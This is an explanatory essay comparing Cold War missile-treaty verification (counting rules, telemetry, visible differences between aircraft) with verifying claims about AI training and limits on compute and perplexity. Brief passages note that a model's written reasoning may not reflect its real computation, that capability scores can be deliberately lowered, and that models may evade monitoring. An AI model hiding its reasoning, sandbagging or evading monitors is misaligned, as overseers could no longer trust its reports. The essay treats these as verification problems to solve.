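# Designing systems to be verifiable, from missile telemetry rules to legible AI

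## What it means to design for verification

Verification means judging from evidence whether a party keeps to an agreed limit or claim. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their long-range nuclear weapons during the Cold War, they relied largely on satellites, radars and inspectors to check each other's compliance. They also changed the weapons themselves, or the rules for counting and testing them, so that the other side could judge compliance with more confidence. These changes are examples of verifiable design, which means choosing how to build, test or record a system so that outsiders can check a claim about it.

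Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems face a related problem when they make claims about how they trained a system or what it will not do. A government or a competitor cannot confirm those claims by using the product. The first step in judging whether verifiable design could help these companies is to look at what it did for missiles.

Definitions of verification differ on which party must act. The Congressional Research Service's 2011 study *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* defines it as the observing country's assessment of whether the other side complies. *Verification*, a 1985 book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, defines it as the observed party demonstrating its compliance through evidence. Verifiable design needs the second idea as well as the first, because an honest party often has to change its own behaviour before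 others can see that it is honest.

### Missiles, and how states watched them

A launcher is what a missile is fired from, such as a silo, a truck or a submarine tube. The warhead rides in a reentry vehicle, a casing that protects it as it falls back through the atmosphere. Some missiles carry multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which deliver warheads to separate targets. Throw-weight is the payload a missile can deliver. *SALT II* (1979), one of the main US-Soviet treaties, defined it as the combined weight of the reentry vehicles, the devices that release and aim them, and the decoys and other aids that help them get past defences. More throw-weight allows more or bigger warheads, so analysts treated it as a rough measure of destructive power.

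Launchers are large and take a long time to build, but the number of warheads under a nose cone can't be seen from orbit. A rival could therefore learn much of what it wanted to know only during a test flight, when the missile left its silo, released its reentry vehicles and radioed measurements, called telemetry, to its own engineers.

States collected such evidence mostly through national technical means, the satellites, radars and listening posts they used to check another state from outside its territory. Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman described the American equipment in a paper for a mock Senate hearing, published as the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979). Photographic satellites could pick out objects six inches to a foot across from 100 miles up, so they could count silos and submarines. Radars tracked test missiles and measured their size, shape and range. Sensors on ships near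 the impact area could detect MIRV tests. Other satellites intercepted telemetry, and analysts could work out a missile's range and throw-weight from the fuel-flow readings.

The treaties legitimised this watching. In 1972 the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced SALT I, which consisted of a treaty on missile defences and an interim agreement on offensive weapons. In it, each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means. SALT II followed in June 1979. Neither country ratified it, but both honoured its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II* (2022). The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, START I, added on-site inspections and large exchanges of data, and lapsed in December 2009. Washington and Moscow signed New START in April 2010, and it was in force from February 2011 until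 5 February 2026. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast by two arms-control specialists, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to respect the old limits for six months without the treaty's definitions or verification. In November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents announced a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their joint statement contained no steps toward limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

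### When a limit is checkable

A limit is verifiable to the extent that breaking it looks different to an observer from keeping it. The limit in the 2002 Moscow Treaty, another US-Russian agreement, did not meet this standard. Each country promised to have no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads on 31 December 2012. As the Congressional Research Service explains, the two never agreed on what counted as a deployed warhead. Each declared its own number, and neither could confirm the other's. The promise also concerned a single day, so nothing either side did before then could breach it. Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, defended the arrangement by arguing that both countries planned to make the cuts anyway, which is a fair reason for not needing verification but does not make the limit verifiable.

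The difference between breach and compliance has a size, and intelligence analysts worked out how to measure it. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, an article by a CIA analyst, used the formula

R = P × L

where P is the odds in favour of a hypothesis before a new piece of evidence, R is the odds afterwards, and L is the likelihood ratio: the chance of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. If foreign troops are twice as likely to move to a border when war is imminent as when it is not, L is 2 and the odds of war double. If they are equally likely to move either way, L is 1 and the analyst has learned nothing, however dramatic the troop movement looks. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter from a CIA training book, has a medical version of the point. A high temperature tells a doctor that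 the patient is ill and very little about which illness it is.

Suppose a treaty bans long-range cruise missiles on a certain type of bomber, and an observer puts the chance of cheating at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The observer looks for a suspicious sign, such as a satellite photograph of an aircraft that seems to carry the missiles. The figures below are invented, and the arithmetic is Zlotnick's.

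| Design | Chance of a sign if the other side cheats | Chance of a sign if it complies | Likelihood ratio of a sign | Belief in cheating after a sign | Belief in cheating after no sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted and banned aircraft look alike | 60% | 60% | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| They look different | 60% | 3% | 20 | 83% | 9% |
| They look different, and test signals stay readable | 95% | 3% | about 32 | 89% | 1% |

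In the second row, the sign multiplies the 1 to 4 odds of cheating by 20, which gives 5 to 1, or 83%. The satellite catches a cheater just as often as in the first row, but the honest party no longer flies permitted aircraft that resemble banned ones. So part of the burden of a distinguishing feature falls on states that were never going to cheat. In the third row, raising the chance of catching a breach from 60% to 95% barely changes what the observer concludes from a sign, but it makes the absence of a sign far more reassuring, lowering belief in cheating from 9% to 1%. An observer who mainly wants to catch cheats should therefore care most about false alarms, while one who wants reassurance should care most about missed breaches.

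The table's fixed percentages don't account for an opponent who knows what observers are looking for. A well-planned deception leaves little trace, which is why *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* warns analysts not to dismiss the possibility merely because they have found no evidence of it. The 95% in the last row holds only if the other side doesn't hide things. Negotiators knew this, and in SALT II each party undertook not to use deliberate concealment that impeded verification.

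The other weakness is the assumption that the chances of detection are independent. Milburn and Watman argued that a new weapon passes through research, development, testing, production and deployment, and that the United States could watch every stage except the first. If it had only an even chance of noticing each of the other four, a secret programme would escape notice with a probability of 0.5⁴, or about 6%. But a government that has learned to hide its test range has probably learned to hide its factory too, and if one successful deception hid all four stages, the chance of escape would be 50%. Milburn and Watman thought the true chance of detection at each stage was much better than even, which helps their case, but the 6% figure is still unreliable because it depends on independence.

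### What a designer can change

Negotiators could make a breach easier for an observer to distinguish from compliance by choosing what to count, specifying how an object must look, or keeping its signals readable. They did little of this at first. According to a declassified study from the NRO, the US agency that operates spy satellites, the agreements of 1972 and 1974 became formal nearly a decade after the weapons they covered had been developed, and the means of verification dated from about the same time as the weapons. SALT II used all three methods. If a launcher of some type had been tested with a MIRVed missile, every launcher of that type counted as MIRVed. Certain bombers needed visible differences that showed whether they could carry long-range cruise missiles. Neither side could encrypt telemetry when doing so impeded verification.

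Applying these methods to AI requires some vocabulary. A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, is a neural network, which is a very long calculation whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips process enormous amounts of text and other data and adjust the weights after each batch. Using the finished model is called inference. During inference the model computes further numbers, called activations, which exist only while it handles a particular input. Many models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, and this text is called the chain of thought.

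The AI counterpart for counting is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Nobody can directly measure how dangerous a model is, just as no satellite could count the warheads inside a nose cone. Operations leave evidence in the chips, electricity and time they use, so a rule can count operations as a proxy for danger. The count needs to be backed by a training record containing the data, code, settings and saved versions of the model that would let someone else check the run.

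Appearance is harder to translate to AI. A missile silo can be seen from outside, but a model is a file of numbers, and two models with opposite behaviour look the same on a disk. The nearest counterpart to appearance is the network's architecture, meaning the way its parts connect. Developers can build networks whose internal parts people can examine and explain, for example by fixing most of the connections at zero. The observable difference would then be inside the model, where only someone with access to the weights could see it.

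An AI model's chain of thought is the counterpart of missile telemetry. Both are by-products of a working system that are useful to outsiders, and the builder can cut off either source of information. A missile designer can do this by encrypting the signal. An AI developer can do it unintentionally, by training a model in a way that moves its reasoning out of the text and into the activations. Unlike telemetry, which comes from instruments that engineers need to be accurate, a model's written reasoning may not match the calculation that produced its answer.

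Cryptographic commitments, one tool for verifying AI, have no close equivalent in missile verification. A commitment is a short fingerprint that a standard mathematical function computes from a file. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and finding a different file that matches is practically impossible. A developer can publish the fingerprint of a training record today, keep the record secret, and show it to an inspector a year later. If the inspector recomputes the fingerprint and it matches the published one, nobody has altered the record since the fingerprint was published. A match doesn't show that the record was accurate in the first place.

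The larger difference between the two fields is who supplies the evidence. States run national technical means whether or not a treaty exists, but the Congressional Research Service notes that inspections and data exchanges operate only within a treaty's framework. A rival can photograph a data centre by satellite and estimate its power supply, but it cannot see from the images which model is being trained there or read the model's reasoning. Nearly everything an outsider would want to check about an AI system has to come through the developer, so AI verification is much more like the cooperative part of arms control verification than the part a rival could carry out alone.

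### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

"Verifiable" is best understood as a matter of degree. The Congressional Research Service (1982) observed that verification experts avoided the word "verifiability" because it implied a certainty that no one could reach. They instead rated the adequacy of verification on five levels of confidence, from high to very low.

In the 1970s the standard was "adequate" verification, meaning high confidence of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the danger. Milburn and Watman defined it in terms of deterrence, as the level of verification that makes timely discovery likely enough to discourage a significant breach. The Reagan administration considered this standard too lax. Its officials believed that Moscow would violate treaties even where it gained no military advantage, and that ignoring such violations would do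 political harm, so they asked for "effective" verification, which would also detect lesser violations. But in 1988 the negotiator Paul Nitze defined "effective" much as others had defined "adequate", as the ability to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added the ability to detect patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk. Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, quotes both Nitze's and Baker's definitions.

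Baker's addition has a drawback. The more legible a system becomes, the more small irregularities an observer will find, and somebody has to decide which of them matter. Hafemeister, a physicist who had worked on these treaties for the Senate, gives an example from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. A 1993 government report listed six Soviet violations, such as parking missiles for a short time outside the boundary of a destruction site. Hafemeister judged none of them militarily significant and put most down to sloppiness. The report gave far less space to the Soviet Union's destruction of 1,846 missiles under the treaty in the same period.

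What counts as significant also depends on the size of the limit. In *FMCT Verification*, an essay on a proposed ban on producing nuclear bomb material, Ford (2009) reasoned that 30 secret warheads would not greatly change the balance for a country that already had 200 or 300, while material for one or two bombs would matter a great deal in a country with none. The same satellites and inspectors could therefore be good enough to verify a high limit but not a total ban. The same would be true of AI limits, since a cap on the total computing power a company uses for training can tolerate some measurement error, but a ban on training any model with a particular dangerous ability would fail if inspectors missed even one such model.

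No treaty is completely verifiable, partly because some breaches will always escape notice and partly because people have to interpret the evidence. More data may not settle the ambiguities analysts face, and the Congressional Research Service describes the final finding of compliance or breach as essentially political. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) proposed judging a treaty by whether detection outpaces evasion, whether the treaty suits the other party's record and the consequences of a breach, and whether remedies can reverse the damage in time. Better design can help directly only with detection. Many American analysts in the 1970s and 1980s expected Washington to detect Soviet violations and do nothing about them, in which case making missiles easier to monitor would have been of little use.

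## Counting rules, from warheads to training compute

A counting rule gives every visible object a fixed value toward a limit, whatever the object carries. Satellite images showed launchers but not how many warheads they carried, and the SALT agreements provided for no inspectors at missile bases, so under a limit on actual warheads each government would have had to trust the other's count.

*SALT II* therefore capped launchers. Each side could have 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 in 1981. At most 1,320 of these could be either launchers for MIRVed missiles or bombers equipped for long-range cruise missiles. At most 1,200 could be launchers for MIRVed missiles, and at most 820 of those could be on land. The treaty also covered ballistic missiles fired from aircraft, which are left aside here.

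The lower ceilings mattered because a cap on launchers alone doesn't limit how many warheads each one carries. A silo with ten warheads counts the same toward the 2,400 as a silo with one. But to apply the lower ceilings, the negotiators had to settle which silos held MIRVed missiles, and they couldn't tell that from satellite images.

### One test counts for every launcher

Their answer was the type rule. Once a country had flight-tested a type of missile with two or more independently targetable reentry vehicles, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, even if the country had also tested it with a single warhead. The Soviet RS-16, RS-18 and RS-20 had all been tested both ways, so they all counted as MIRVed. A silo that contained or fired a MIRVed missile counted as a MIRV launcher, and so did every other silo of the same type, except test and training silos.

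So if Moscow put a single-warhead RS-18 in a silo, that silo still took up one of the 820 places. This penalized a country that really had loaded a single warhead, but observers no longer had to know what was inside a particular silo, which nobody could determine. They only had to know whether the owner had ever tested that kind of missile with several warheads, and testing is much harder to hide than loading.

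The type rule depends on telling one type of silo from another, which seems to have been a problem in two Soviet missile fields. Under a common understanding attached to the treaty, every long-range missile launcher in the Derazhnya and Pervomaysk areas counted as MIRVed. The text gives no reason, but probably the fields held both MIRVed and single-warhead missiles, in silos too similar for satellites to tell apart reliably, so Washington would accept only the higher count. The next clause of the treaty fits this explanation, because it required launchers for MIRVed missiles to look different from the outside if either side built or converted them after the treaty took effect.

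### From launchers to warheads

The type rule identified the MIRV launchers but did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. To do that, the negotiators again used the test record, freezing each existing type of land-based missile at the largest number of reentry vehicles it had carried in a flight test by 1 May 1979. The limit was ten for the RS-20, six for the RS-18, four for the RS-16 and seven for the American Minuteman III. They reasoned that no general would rely on a missile to deliver more warheads than it had delivered in a test.

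Engineers could evade a simple count of released warheads, though. Before each release, the device carrying the reentry vehicles turns and adjusts its speed to aim the next one. A missile could perform twelve of these manoeuvres but release only ten vehicles, and its designers would still learn most of what they needed to know about carrying twelve. So the parties agreed to count the manoeuvres, whether or not a reentry vehicle was released. Each side could follow the other's manoeuvres partly through telemetry. Manoeuvres for releasing decoys didn't count, provided they differed from those for releasing warheads.

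A designer can fit more reentry vehicles into a missile's fixed throw-weight by making each one lighter. The rules therefore also barred both sides from testing or deploying an existing MIRVed land-based missile with a reentry vehicle lighter than the lightest already flown on that type. A single-warhead missile with an aiming device had to carry a reentry vehicle weighing at least half the missile's throw-weight, which left little capacity for a second warhead.

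Under these rules, anyone with satellite photographs could calculate the maximum number of warheads ready to fire. For every 100 RS-20 silos in the pictures, the Soviet Union could have no more than 100 × 10 = 1,000 warheads ready to fire from them. The US State Department's *START Treaty*, the text of START I, uses the same ratio of ten warheads per missile. It allowed each side 154 deployed heavy missiles, which in practice meant RS-20s, and 1,540 warheads on them. The calculation doesn't require anyone to inspect the warheads, but it does require that a silo hold one missile at a time, so the parties to SALT II also agreed not to store spare missiles at launch sites or develop systems for reloading silos quickly.

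The ceiling could be well above the true number. The United States had tested the Minuteman III with seven reentry vehicles but deployed it with no more than three, so 100 missiles had a ceiling of 700 warheads and carried at most 300. It also promised in writing not to test or deploy the missile with more than three. The Soviet Union could watch for tests that broke this promise, but it had to trust the United States on deployment.

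### Overcounting and undercounting

A counting rule overcounts when it assigns an object more weapons than it carries, and undercounts when it assigns fewer. The negotiators of START I deliberately included rules of both kinds.

START I limited warheads directly, to 6,000 on each side, but these were "attributed" warheads, counted by a number that the treaty assigned to each type of missile or bomber. For existing missiles, the two governments wrote the number into a shared database. For a new missile, it was the largest number of reentry vehicles in any flight test, again counting release manoeuvres that released nothing. Most new missiles also had a minimum, so that a country could not build a large missile, test it with two warheads, have it counted as two, and add more in a crisis. The minimum was 40% of the missile's throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle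 tested on it, rounded down. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new missile can lift 4,000 kg and its lightest reentry vehicle weighs 300 kg. Dividing 1,600 by 300 gives 5.3, so the missile counts as at least five warheads even if it has never flown with more than two.

A country that had deployed fewer warheads than the rule assumed could lower the numbers attributed to certain existing missiles, by up to 1,250 warheads in all, if it made the change hard to reverse. To cut more than two warheads per missile, it had to destroy the platform that held the reentry vehicles and fit a new one. Missiles of the same type with different attributed numbers could not share a base. This is a fairly pure example of verifiable design, since the owner rebuilds working hardware so that the count comes closer to what the missile carries.

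By contrast, the treaties undercounted bombers. START I attributed ten warheads to each American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles, up to 150 aircraft, although SALT II had let a B-52 carry up to twenty. The Soviet figure was eight, for up to 180 aircraft. A bomber that carried other nuclear weapons, such as gravity bombs, counted as one warhead however many it could hold. New START counted every deployed heavy bomber as one. The usual defence of this undercounting is that bombers take hours to reach their targets and so are poorly suited to a surprise attack, and both governments were content to encourage a shift toward them. The rule also misled neither side, because each knew roughly what the other's bombers could carry.

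Overcounting means an honest owner has weapons it doesn't have counted toward its limit, while undercounting leaves its rival facing weapons that are left out of the count. For outsiders to trust the ceiling, the rule has to err upward, even though the owner will object.

### Counting computation

AI regulators chose to count training compute partly because, like launchers, it leaves evidence that outsiders can look for. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that compute also appealed to regulators because they could use it to roughly predict what a new model would be able to do. Researchers had found "scaling laws", regular relationships between the size of a training run and the performance of the resulting model.

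The two best-known thresholds are in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to carry "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. SB 53 applies above 10²⁶, and its count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and rewards the model for doing tasks well. The European presumption works a little like the type rule, since a model that crosses a measurable line is presumed dangerous whatever it can actually do. But the developer can try to show that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can also designate models below the line.

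Missile rules held up because the quantity they counted remained a good measure of the threat. An RS-20 built to carry ten warheads in 1979 still carried ten in 1989. AI developers, however, get more capability from each training operation as they improve their data, algorithms and model designs, so a fixed threshold catches fewer and fewer of the models it was written for, even if no one cheats. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, revealed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) notes that outside estimates had been far higher. McCandlish may not have counted operations the way California law does, but some of the most capable models in the world plainly sit near or below a threshold that legislators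 set to single them out.

Inference also weakens the thresholds, because neither law counts computation used after training has finished. Many current models do better on hard problems if they can write out a longer chain of thought, which takes more of this computation. On a well-known mathematics competition test, a hundredfold increase in it raised one early reasoning model's score from roughly 20% to 80%. A regulator who knew that model's exact training compute would still not have known which score to expect.

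### The proposal to limit perplexity

If inputs have become a poor guide, a regulator could measure what comes out of training. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, made this case for the company in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text it has not seen before.

A language model reads a passage piece by piece and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Its loss is the average of −log p over the passage, where p is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. Its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, if the logarithms are natural. If a passage has three pieces and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, the loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69) / 3, or about 0.92, and the perplexity is about 2.5. This means the model's uncertainty was, on average, equivalent to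 an even choice among two and a half options. Better models have lower loss and perplexity. Since the two always move together, people in this debate use the terms almost interchangeably, and OpenAI reports the loss under the name "log-perplexity".

Perplexity, unlike a count of operations, accounts for improvements in efficiency. If a company learns to train an equally good predictor with a tenth of the computation, its compute total falls but its perplexity does not change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a researcher at the evaluation group METR who prefers it to compute for this reason. OpenAI's published figures also fall as its models improve. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the company reported log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and said that a model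 at about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. It expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested perplexity as the shared measure and said that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. In arms-control terms, the proposal has a unit of account, but as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, it doesn't specify where the first limit should sit, who would check compliance,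 or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss figures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The main limitation of loss as a measure is that it describes the model after pretraining and omits whatever reinforcement learning adds. Kaplan's evidence combines OpenAI's loss figures with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges results from many tests into one number. The figures below are from Faisal's account.

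| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but no upper bound, and a counting rule needs an upper bound. An American analyst could infer from the tested maximum that an RS-20 had at most ten warheads, whereas a regulator can infer from loss only that a model has at least a certain level of capability. The capability scores come from a competitor of OpenAI's, but the losses are OpenAI's own. Before Kaplan replied, Mowshowitz had seen the same pattern in OpenAI's chart, with most of the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 coming from work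 after pretraining.

凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives more detail on Kaplan's other objections, which are about how companies would behave under a cap. A developer could evade the limit at almost no cost by adjusting its training so that the loss came out worse while the model stayed just as strong. A cap on pretraining alone would also push companies toward heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the practice settings in which a model earns its rewards, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

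This last worry has a parallel in SALT. Capping launchers made adding warheads the easier way to expand an arsenal, and capping pretraining would likewise make reinforcement learning the easier way to improve a model. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights another of Anthropic's points, that companies could use a pause to find better ways to train. The cap would then hold back one model for a while but have less effect on the next.

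Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a perplexity cap. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the frontier of such models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the finding carried over to the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov doubts that it carries over neatly, since these companies would put more effort into everything after pretraining once a cap was in force. More progress would then continue under the cap, so half is an optimistic figure. Still, halving the pace by limiting one number would be a considerable achievement, and the estimate is a better argument for capping perplexity than critics usually allow.

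Loss is also harder to compare between companies than silos are between countries, because each company measures loss on its own data. Kaplan points out that only the shapes of the OpenAI and Anthropic curves can therefore be compared, not their heights. Mowshowitz adds that companies split text into different pieces before a model processes it, which also changes the score. A common limit would need a shared test text that nobody had trained on and that someone trustworthy kept secret.

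### Choosing a proxy

A good proxy is visible to the other side, hard to game and closely tied to what people fear. Launchers were visible and very hard to fake, and the type rule and the tested maximum tied them to warheads well enough. Training compute is partly visible, but it predicts capability less well every year. Perplexity tracks capability more closely than compute does, at least as a lower bound. But outsiders can't see it, so a company that games it takes much less risk than a country that hides a missile test.

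Kaplan would add measures more closely tied to the danger: the model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results. These measures depend entirely on access, and developers can game capability tests too. A developer that wanted a low score could give the model few tools and little time to reason.

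One possible fix, borrowed from START I, is to attribute to each model the best score that any version of it has reached, as the treaty attributed to a new missile the most warheads it had ever carried. But a missile's tested maximum could change only with another flight test, which the other side would probably see, whereas a model's score can rise through further training that nobody outside can observe. By Faisal's account, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. A regulator who had attributed 130 to models at that level of pretraining would soon have been ten points too low. An attributed value for AI would therefore need a generous margin above the tested one, much as the 40% rule counted warheads that a missile had room for but had never flown with.

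Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, accept overcounting. They want to limit the computation that companies spend on making AI more capable, and they would rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up progress. They say the simplest definition that would hold up against evasion counts everything an AI company does. They then make exceptions, including for safety research and access for outside users. Companies could relabel other work to fit these exceptions, so Westover and Sheffield suggest dropping the ones for narrow safety work and narrow product development if these prove too hard to judge. Without the safety exception, a company at its limit would have to choose between safety research and a better model.

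## Distinguishability: making permitted and limited systems look different

A counting rule sets how much each object counts, but an observer still has to know which objects to count. The type rule counted every silo of a tested type. The same approach to aircraft would have penalised a country for every old bomber it had turned into a tanker or patrol plane. SALT II therefore let a country take an aircraft out of the count by visibly altering it. The aim was distinguishability, meaning that an outside observer can tell the permitted and limited versions of a system apart.

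### Two standards in SALT II

*SALT II Text* (1979) contains two standards for a visible difference. The stronger is the functionally related observable difference, a visible feature that indicates whether an aircraft can perform the limited mission, such as launching cruise missiles with a range above 600 km. Satellites and other national technical means had to be able to verify it. The weaker is the externally observable difference. The treaty never defines this term, but the wording requires only that two versions look different from outside, so the feature need not be related to what the aircraft can do.

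If an air force seals the bomb bays of its tankers, an observer who sees a sealed bay learns that the aircraft can't drop bombs until somebody reopens the bay, which takes time and may be visible. If the air force instead paints a white stripe on the tankers' tails, the stripe is useful only while the owner is honest, because a cheat can paint it on a working bomber in an afternoon. In Zlotnick's terms, the stripe has a likelihood ratio close to 1, unlike the sealed bay.

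An owner who wanted to exclude an aircraft from the count altogether always had to meet the stronger standard. The weaker standard applied to heavy bombers already in service, such as the B-52, and distinguished those that carried long-range cruise missiles from those that didn't. This was a fairly small concession, because these bombers counted toward the overall ceiling of 2,400 either way. The visible difference determined only whether they also counted toward the lower ceiling of 1,320.

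### Tankers, bombers and silos

The Soviet Union used 31 Myasishchev aircraft as tankers. SALT II defined a bomber by what its type was originally built to carry, so these still counted as heavy bombers and would have taken up 31 of the 2,250 places available from 1981. Moscow agreed to give them functionally related differences within six months of the treaty's entry into force, and could choose which alterations to make. Neither country ratified the treaty, so the six months never formally began.

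The negotiators were more lenient with the Tu-142, a submarine-hunting aircraft closely related to the Tu-95 bomber. They agreed to regard it as a different type in its current configuration and did not ask for any alteration. They added that the exemption set no precedent, probably because it depended on the aircraft's designation. Observers had to accept that a Tu-142 was not a bomber and keep watching in case its configuration changed.

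The United States marked its cruise-missile B-52s in the weaker way, by adding a feature to the limited aircraft rather than to the permitted ones. According to AirVectors, an aviation history website, 98 B-52Gs received the missiles from 1982, and small extensions at the roots of their wings, called strakelets, made them recognisable under SALT II. Strakelets don't help a bomber carry missiles, so a government that wanted to cheat could leave them off. The United States had little reason to do so, because the Carter administration valued the impression that a visibly advanced weapon would make, as Huisken (1980) explains in *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control*.

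START I kept the idea for the B-1, where covers over the joints for cruise-missile pylons helped to distinguish bombers equipped for other nuclear weapons. This is closer to a functional difference than a strakelet, because a pylon can't be attached to a covered joint, but covers wear out and need replacing. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Unclassified Attachments to U.S. Opening Plenary Statement for JCIC-XXVI (Part 1)* (2004) shows the American delegation to the treaty's compliance commission still trying to settle an issue about replacement covers thirteen years after the treaty was signed.

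SALT II required new and converted silos for MIRVed missiles to look different from other silos. The requirement also covered missile submarines, but it exempted programmes already under way. Since the treaty also barred additional silos, on land the rule mainly affected conversions. Another clause restricted what silos could hold instead of how they looked. It allowed a silo's internal volume to grow by no more than 32%, so the largest missiles wouldn't fit in silos built for smaller ones.

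### Systems that looked alike

The SS-16 was a Soviet intercontinental missile with three stages, and the SS-20, a mobile missile aimed mainly at Europe and Asia, used the first two of them. Huisken puts the SS-20's range at more than 3,000 miles, or about 4,800 km. Among land-based missiles, SALT II covered only those with ranges above 5,500 km, so the SS-20 fell outside it. By the end of 1979 the Soviet Union had about 140 SS-20 launchers in operation and was producing three to five more each month. If the SS-16 had remained legal, an American analyst looking at a mobile launcher might not have known which missile it held, and Soviet crews might have converted SS-20s into SS-16s by adding a third stage.

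The negotiators dealt with this by banning the SS-16 altogether. Moscow promised not to produce, test or deploy it, and not to produce its third stage, its reentry vehicle or the device that aimed the reentry vehicle. The treaty doesn't explain the choice of parts, but an SS-20 would have needed them to become an SS-16. American observers no longer had to tell legal SS-16s from SS-20s, since any SS-16 was a breach.

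A similar problem arose in 1987, when the treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the SS-20 but allowed the Soviet Union to build the intercontinental SS-25, whose first stage resembled the SS-20's. This time both governments accepted inspectors, and the United States stationed a permanent team at the gate of the missile factory in Votkinsk, with X-ray equipment to examine what came out.

Cruise missiles, which fly low and under power like small pilotless aircraft, were even harder to tell apart. Huisken's monograph opens with the observation that nobody can reliably deduce a cruise missile's range or warhead by inspecting it from outside, monitoring its test flights or noting what carries it. SALT II dealt with range in the usual way. If a cruise missile had flown more than 600 km, its whole type counted as long-range, and a shorter-range missile was exempt only if its design was visibly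 different. This rule did not distinguish nuclear from conventional warheads. The American navy's nuclear and conventional Tomahawks shared an airframe 21 inches wide, sized to fit a torpedo tube, and submarines carried them out of sight. START I did not limit sea-launched cruise missiles. Washington and Moscow instead exchanged political declarations of how many nuclear ones they planned to deploy, up to 880 each, with no inspections to check them.

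American analysts could see the Backfire, a Soviet bomber, but could not agree on what it was for. Croker, an American air force colonel, traces the dispute in *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*. Preliminary estimates put the bomber's maximum range at 4,775 to 5,200 nautical miles, enough to reach the United States, but the CIA and the Pentagon's intelligence agency later disagreed. The aircraft had a visible probe for refuelling in the air, which could extend its range. Washington preferred not to discuss refuelling because its own bombers depended on it and it wanted to keep its tankers out of the talks. By May 1975 the argument had become so bitter that the chief American negotiator ordered the delegation to stop trying to define "heavy bomber", and the Backfire stayed out of the count.

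### When limits are feasible

*Dual Use Deception* (2023), by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, builds a general theory of arms control on distinguishability, meaning how easily military uses of a technology can be told apart from civilian ones. This depends on the technology's physical characteristics, how far military and civilian development diverge, how each side deploys the technology, and how quickly an owner could convert one version into the other.

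Their other variable is integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The more integrated a technology is, the more inspectors would learn by accident. A visit to a drone factory to check a limit on armed drones might also expose the design of every other drone made there. Nuclear plants are fairly isolated, so inspecting them reveals little about a country's other forces.

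| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles after 1970: treaties met few obstacles of this kind | Warships and aircraft: treaties relied on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: treaties needed intrusive inspections, and states accepted them | Cyber weapons, recent drones and satellites after 1970: almost no treaties |

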